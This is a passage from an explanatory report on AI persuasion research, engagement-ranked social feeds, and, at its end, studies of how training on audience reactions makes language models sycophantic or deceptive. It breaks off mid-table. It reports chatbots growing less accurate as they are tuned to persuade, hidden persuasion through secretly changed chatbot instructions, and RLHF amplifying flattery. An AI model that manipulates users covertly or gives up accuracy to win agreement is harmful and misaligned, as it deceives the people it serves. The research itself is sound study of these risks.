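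Special training may also improve written messages. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on persuasive arguments. Its texts changed attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations more than those of the same model without this training. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing measurable, but with 835 participants in five groups, the study could easily have missed a small gain. Training on examples helped here, whereas only the reward model helped in the conversation experiments.

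### Choosing replies by their predicted effect on opinion

The reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* resembles the ones that score advertisements, except that it learned from changes of opinion instead of clicks. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o, along with each person's opinion before and after. They then trained another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it would be.

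In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies to each message from the participant, and 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored each reply, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Each turn was therefore a test of many variants, with the reward model's scores used in place of audience responses.

This method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of this size can run on a laptop, so a company that restricts political persuasion in its own chatbot can't prevent others from building a persuasive one this way.

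Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their 20 candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to help much. The reward model also chose only among replies that followed the same persuasion strategy. Letting it choose between strategies might have produced larger gains.

The researchers trained the reward model once, on earlier conversations, and did not update it with the results of the conversations it steered, so this was not a closed loop.

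### More claims, less accuracy

Chatbots that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to find and check 466,769 claims. On a sample, the AI's ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Some strategies from psychology, including moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

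Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but most changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selection by the reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points. They made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conversations and about one in an average conversation.

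Inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more evidence runs out of accurate claims.

In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone who trains a chatbot only on changes of opinion would therefore get no signal that its accuracy is falling.

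### Chatbots against campaign videos

The first direct comparisons with campaign material found no advantage for AI conversation. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased support for the immigrant tuition policy by about 13 points, the same as a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who could not afford college. In a second experiment, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three policies, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

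Newer models have since become more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants. The first, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The table shows the percentage-point increase, relative to a placebo group, in the share of people who took the side the message argued for.

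| Policy and side argued | Chatbots | Campaign video |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state college fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Against a $15 federal minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 (adjusted from an earlier study) |

The immigration result is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbots or the video within the same experiment. The chatbots' lead of 6.8 points is far larger than chance would produce, and even Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four, was more persuasive than the video.

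The minimum wage comparison is less reliable. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used a result from their 2025 study, in which the video had an effect of 9.7 points. They then gave more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which lowered the estimate to 5.9. This adjustment can correct only for traits that both surveys recorded, but the chatbots were more persuasive than the video even without it.

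The change since the earlier tie may not be due entirely to better models, because the instructions also changed. The 2025 chatbots followed guidelines based on training materials for canvassers, which included listening, building rapport and using simple language. The newer ones were told either simply to persuade or to use information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* had found that a canvassing strategy did worse than a plain instruction. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much, with a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 281.

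The information instruction, copied word for word from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, had no overall advantage this time. The second experiment, in November 2025, shows that its effect depended on the model.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates. The loss for GPT seems more likely to be real, because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction in the first experiment, by 4.4 points. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, and people's opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. However, a chatbot may urge action mainly when someone already seems to be changing their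 mind. A sender would be wise to test instructions on each new model.

People also spent far more time with the chatbots. The immigration video lasted 43 seconds, enough for roughly 110 spoken words, while conversations could last more than eight minutes. The experiment shows that a typical AI conversation persuades more than a typical advertisement, but the video probably persuaded more per minute.

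### Elections

Voters know more about presidential candidates than about college fees, so their choice of candidate should be harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports tests of chatbots during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, as well as on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and rely on facts.

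Three to five rounds of conversation with an AI shifted candidate preference more than video advertisements typically do. This comparison is indirect because the advertisement figures came from earlier experiments with other participants.

Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 35 Americans who had not planned to vote for Trump switched to him after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot. The equivalent figure for the pro-Harris chatbot was one in 21. In Canada and Poland, it was roughly one in ten. These are raw counts, so they may include people who would have changed their answers without a chatbot. The American figures were probably lower because nearly everyone had an opinion of Trump by late 2024.

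Nature Asia (2025) reports that arguments about policy were more persuasive than arguments about a candidate's personality. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful.

### How long the effect lasts and whether people act

Part of the effect lasts for weeks. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. The effect of Chen and colleagues' 2025 chatbot fell from 13 points to about 5 after five weeks, and the effect of the teacher's video faded at the same rate.

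The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore want to hold its conversations shortly before people vote, but many have already decided by then.

AI conversation can also get people to act immediately. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask UK adults to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

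But the chatbots that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero. The information strategy was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures. Signatures rose mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who didn't. A change of opinion is therefore another proxy metric, and a campaign that wants donations or turnout would have to train its chatbot on those outcomes.

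Conversations can also have large effects on donations. In the last experiment with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

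### The cost of getting voters to talk

Most participants in these studies were paid. To find out what it costs to get other people to talk with a chatbot, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting users to do so. Even when they offered $1, fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw the invitation wrote at least two messages. The researchers then estimated the cost per person persuaded.

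| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 payment, through Meta advertisements | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers assumed that it would keep all of its survey effect in the real world, while a video would keep 1%. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. At the median estimate of 14%, a video would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbot lost half of its effect, it would cost between about $96 and $147 per person. Depending on the assumptions, either method could be many times cheaper than the other.

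The number of people who would have these conversations is a firmer limit. The survey site had about 110,000 active US users, so AI conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500. The researchers estimate that showing the Meta invitation to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. That could matter in a very close race, but it would be a small effect for an invitation shown to half the country's adults.

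Survey conversations may be more useful to a campaign as training data. At $2.39 each, the 56,283 conversations used to train the reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* would cost about $135,000. A large campaign could afford that, so a shortage of data is less of an obstacle to training a persuasive chatbot than to training a model that writes persuasive advertisements.

### A test in everyday use

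A company that runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to recruit anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could achieve by secretly changing the chatbot's instructions. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their view of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of the others had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

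Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the hidden persuasion had a small, just statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Lack of exposure only partly explains the weaker effect. Even among people who received the hidden arguments because of the changed instructions, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. Passing remarks are much weaker than a sustained argument, and the hidden remarks about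 basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one.

People who used the persuasive version were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. A company might get larger effects by making its chatbot argue more forcefully, or by training the model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. But more forceful arguments would also be easier to detect.

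Some conversations about politics now start without any of these tricks. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns in the 2026 midterms experimented with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes other voters who approached chatbots themselves. These requests are still a tiny part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about one in 200 US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

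## What harm has optimizing feeds for engagement done?

The chatbots in those experiments had instructions to change particular opinions. Social media companies mostly optimize for how much people watch, click and comment, so any change in what users believe or how they feel is a side effect. Critics blame this optimization for political hatred, false beliefs, compulsive use and teenage depression. Experiments support some of these claims much better than others.

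### How a feed ranks posts

For every post that a user might see, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely that user is to react in various ways. The feed's software then combines the predictions into one number and puts the posts with the highest numbers at the top:

score = sum of (weight of each reaction × its predicted probability)

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

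The table compares two posts using invented probabilities. The weights are simplified from those Facebook adopted in 2018, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021. A like counts for 1 point, a plain reshare for 5 and a substantial comment for 30.

| Post | Like | Reshare | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.55 |
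| A furious political post | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1.40 |

The political post ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If a comment counted the same as a like, the photo would lead by 0.26 to 0.24. The formula also gives a comment the same 30 points whether it expresses delight or disgust.

Companies A/B test whole ranking systems against each other, much as newsrooms test headlines. Twitter found in its own tests that people spent more time on the platform when their timeline was ranked for engagement than when it showed the newest posts first.

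### When people choose what they don't want

Platforms usually treat engagement as a sign that people like what they see. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

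Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats only the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q. Each item it wants is worth v on average, and every item takes up time the user could have spent on something else worth W.

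A session therefore has two phases. The considered self enjoys an average of 1/(1 − q) items before it has had enough. The user then keeps scrolling on impulse for another p/(1 − p) items and gets nothing from them. Adding the phases together gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9, so that the considered self wants ten items.

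| Chance of an impulsive "one more" (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform used tests to raise p from 0 to 0.9, its sessions would nearly double, but its users would lose 90% of the benefit. At 0.95, the considered self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stays away. The model thus explains why a heavy user might suddenly delete their account.

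The platform can't tell from session length alone how much users benefit. If it had found content so good that the considered self wanted 19 items, sessions would also last 19 items, but the net benefit would be 19 instead of 1. Much real content is both more valuable and harder to put down, so engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that only wants to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. But their model can't show how often the problem occurs. The model also assumes that people can foresee how much they will get out of a visit, and someone who can't may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

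A survey experiment with 4,120 people found some sign of the same conflict. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) varied how many toxic posts participants saw. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%. But there was suggestive evidence that participants wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. This pattern did not appear for posts that were merely profane, which participants found more entertaining than clean ones.

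### Two changes of metric

YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the loss because it considered watch time a better sign that people valued a video. It later concluded that watch time was an imperfect measure too, and began asking viewers to rate videos out of five stars.

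Critics argued that optimizing watch time led viewers down "rabbit holes" of ever more extreme videos. Milli and colleagues summarize later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so deliberate choice may explain much of the viewing. However, some of these studies used data from after January 2019, when YouTube began recommending borderline videos less often, so they can't rule out a stronger effect in earlier years.

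In January 2018 Facebook adopted a metric it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the feed would show more from friends and family and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The metric heavily weighted comments and reshares, as in the holiday photo example.

The documents in *The Wall Street Journal* show that Facebook's own researchers soon warned that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content, and that publishers and parties were turning to outrage to get reactions. One political party in Poland told the company that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, argued that a feed optimized for likes, comments and reshares would keep favouring polarizing and hateful content.

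Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan hostility had been growing for decades before the company existed. The reply is reasonable up to a point, because a party that complains about an algorithm may also be excusing its own behaviour, and the documents don't include an experiment on whether the change made users more hostile.

A later change shows that Facebook could have avoided some of the harm. It had counted an "angry" reaction as five likes, and in September 2020 it cut the weight to zero. *The Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall.

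### What engagement ranking amplifies

Milli and colleagues separated the effect of Twitter's algorithm from users' choices to follow angry accounts, which might by themselves explain why angry posts get more engagement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person, the first ten the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

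The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's set would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17).

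Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and felt both angrier and a little happier after reading them. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. For politics, at least, Twitter's proxy metric led it to show people posts they said they did not want.

Ranking by what people say they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

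The participants rated each tweet straight after reading it, so the study can't show whether the feelings lasted. A longer experiment gives some indication. William Brady and colleagues built feeds for 2,000 users of Bluesky, which lets outsiders do this, and randomly assigned the users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

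People with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. But they did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Results on a commercial platform may differ, because Bluesky's users lean left and the researchers designed this algorithm to resemble commercial ones.

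### Does hostility keep people on a platform?

If toxic posts keep users on a platform longer, a company loses money by removing them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this with 742 people who installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them, removing about 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen.

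Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. People saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, so a platform that reduces toxicity in its feed may lose users to one that doesn't. The participants' own posts and comments also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. This conflicts with the Bluesky result, perhaps because hiding toxic replies changes a conversation more than reordering a feed does.

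*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes the largest experiment on feed ranking, run in India with a video platform similar to TikTok that has about 200 million users. For a month, the platform gave two million users randomly chosen posts instead of personalized ones, while six million kept the normal feed. The random feed cut the number of toxic posts that people viewed by 27%, but it also cut their time on the platform by 35%.

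Personalization increased the number of toxic posts shown to people who had watched the most toxic content before the experiment, and reduced it for those who had watched the least. The first group saw 38 toxic posts in a month with the normal feed and about half as many with the random feed. The second group saw 10 with the normal feed and 13 with the random one.

People also made up for part of the change, because those with the random feed were 18% more likely to share a toxic post they saw. Kalra concludes that users' tastes matter more than what the algorithm shows them. This supports the platforms' usual defence that a feed reflects demand, although a month is too short to show how those tastes formed.

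The business probably doesn't depend on hostility, though. In the Bluesky experiment, a third feed reduced the influence of extreme users, and after the election people enjoyed the platform more with this feed than with the engagement-ranked one. A company might still hesitate to switch, because enjoyment brings in advertising revenue only if people also stay on the platform.

### Political attitudes

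Anger in a feed does not necessarily change what people believe. During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments that altered the feeds of consenting users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which some Facebook and Instagram users got chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

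The chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so the experiment compared two flawed ways of choosing posts.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the "echo chamber" theory more directly. The researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. Experiments that removed reshared posts or political advertisements had similar results.

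Some researchers distrusted these findings because Meta was involved. A more specific problem is that Meta had introduced temporary measures against misinformation around the election, so the normal feed may have contained less misinformation than usual. Even so, several large experiments have found that changing adults' feeds for a few months has little effect on their politics.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the null results. All the participants in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment had already used the algorithm for years. If it had influenced which accounts they followed, switching it off would not undo that. In summer 2023, without the company's help, the researchers paid 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. A quarter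 of them had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching the feed algorithm on moved opinions to the right. People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

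This is the best evidence that a commercial feed can change political opinions, but it depends on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed and may differ from other users. The algorithm did not make them more hostile to the other party or change which party they supported. The rightward shift may also be specific to X, where the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media. Another platform that optimized for engagement might push opinions the other way, or not at all.

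Moving hostile posts down the feed has a more direct effect on how people feel about their opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to detect posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. A browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, including three days when their feeds were left unchanged.

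Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100. Warmth rose by 2.1 points (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) with fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 points with more. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. Anger while scrolling also changed by about five points out of 100 in each direction, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment.

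Neither change had a significant effect on engagement. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts as a group got more than nonpolitical ones. An engagement-ranked feed may therefore amplify hostility partly by showing more political posts of every kind.

The effect was smaller in a test of realistic alternatives. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives from September 2024 to February 2025. The changes included promoting constructive posts, moving toxic ones down and adding reliable news. Together the five alternatives reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100.

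Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw many normally ranked posts. Changing everything they saw could have a larger effect.

### Compulsive use and wellbeing

There is good evidence that many adults use social media more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, and part of the reduction lasted after the payments stopped. People also used a free tool to limit their own use, which they would have had no reason to do if they were content with their habits. The economists estimate that self-control problems account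 for 31% of social media use.

This fits the model of impulsive and considered choice, but it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from ranking. People may also pick up their phones because they're bored or a friend has messaged them.

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform find a small gain in wellbeing. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports one such experiment from the 2022 French presidential election and combines it with earlier studies. On average, deactivating Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Leaving Facebook also removes news from friends, arguments and advertisements, so this gain does not measure the harm done by the feed's ranking. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found any effect on wellbeing when they changed only the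 ranking.

Most of the evidence on young people is correlational. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing (a correlation of about 0.06). Even this weak link could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. But an average across all teenagers and all kinds of screen use could hide serious harm to a minority.

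A natural experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Facebook opened to US colleges one after another in its first years, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. But the rollout came before Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, so ranking by engagement can't explain the result. It seems more likely that students felt worse because they compared their lives with other students' lives.

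The most relevant randomized study paid adults to deactivate Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Their emotional state improved by 0.04 standard deviations on average, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the gain came mainly from women under 25. No comparably large experiment has changed the feeds of children or younger teenagers.

Meta's own surveys have been a major part of the public argument. According to one internal slide from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for 11 of the 12 problems studied, girls who struggled were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it hurt. Both sides rely on teenagers' guesses about what causes their feelings. Those guesses are worth investigating, but they are weak evidence of an effect.

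### Trials and regulators

US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so recent lawsuits have focused on how companies design their products. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A separate verdict in New Mexico had come a day earlier. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who saw the two verdicts as the end of the industry's "free rein".

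The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million. In June, the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The companies then appealed, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) notes that the case could influence future lawsuits. The sum is trivial for companies of this size, but many similar awards would not be. The verdict is evidence about harm to one person, not an estimate of how many others the platforms have hurt.

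The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so regulators don't have to prove that a platform injured a particular user. On February 6, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke this law, partly because its endless supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that a fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion in revenue that ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

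In July the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and could fine the company up to $12 billion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU*. In November the EU told TikTok to change how its "For You" feed ranks content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

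In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, autoplay and infinite scroll make it easier for a user's impulsive self to continue. The effect depends on the content, just as automatically refilling a bowl is a problem with potato chips but not with salad. A rule against autoplay would therefore protect some users and merely inconvenience others.

### Which harms are well supported?

The best-supported finding is that engagement ranking shows people more political posts that are angry and hostile than a chronological feed would, including posts they say they don't want. It also clearly increases the time people spend on a platform, and many adults would like to spend less. Researchers still dispute whether engagement ranking has damaged teenagers' mental health. Some young people have probably suffered serious harm, but the available studies can't show how many, or separate the effect of ranking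 from that of social media as a whole.

The effects on politics are also disputed, though the range of plausible answers is narrower. Showing people fewer hostile posts makes them feel slightly warmer toward their political opponents, and X's algorithm moved some opinions on current issues. No experiment has found that ranking greatly changes partisan hostility or makes people switch parties. Evidence of an effect on false beliefs is similarly weak. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media, and that a survey that followed American adults in 2016 found no clear relation between Facebook use and political misperceptions.

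None of these experiments measure how ranking affects what gets posted, because they change what some users see while politicians, publishers and other users keep writing for the old ranking. If the Polish party's account is accurate, Facebook's 2018 change led politicians to write angrier posts. People with a chronological feed would see those posts too, so comparing them with users of the normal feed would miss that part of the harm.

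## Does training AI on audience reactions make it deceptive or manipulative?

Some politicians deliberately write angrier posts to suit a feed's ranking, but a language model trained on audience reactions can learn to flatter people or make false claims without anyone choosing it, because the training strengthens whatever gets the best reactions. Experiments have produced this effect in small models with simulated audiences, and it probably contributed to the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025. The size of the effect varies a lot, and one of the most striking published figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

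### How a small advantage grows

Suppose a model writes two drafts of each advertisement, an audience picks one, and the developer then trains the model to write like the winners. At first, one draft in ten contains an exaggeration, and an exaggerated draft beats an honest one 52% of the time. If p is the share of drafts that exaggerate, and training reproduces the mix of winners exactly, each round changes the share to

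p + 0.04 × p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) reflects how often an exaggerated draft is compared with an honest one, and 0.04 is twice the two-point advantage. The share of exaggerated drafts reaches about 20% after 20 rounds and half after about 55. If exaggeration won 60% of the time, it would reach half in about 12 rounds. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. A tester would need nearly 5,000 contests between the two kinds of draft to reliably tell a 52% win rate from a coin toss. If honest drafts win 52% of the time instead, the share of exaggerated drafts shrinks by the same arithmetic.

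*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result for the standard method of training a model on people's preferences. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. In the analysis, each possible answer has a reward r, and training multiplies the answer's probability by a weight proportional to e^(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Sycophancy grows exactly when sycophantic answers have a higher average weight than the others. Because the weights are exponential, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if flattering answers have a lower reward on average. If the model almost never flatters before this training, there is little sycophancy to amplify.

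### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people, simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from short biographies, chose between them. One training method had the model imitate the versions that the majority preferred. The other also had it predict the simulated people's comments.

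GPT-4o then checked the texts for five kinds of misconduct. The table shows the percentage of texts it flagged, with a slash between the results for the two training methods.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
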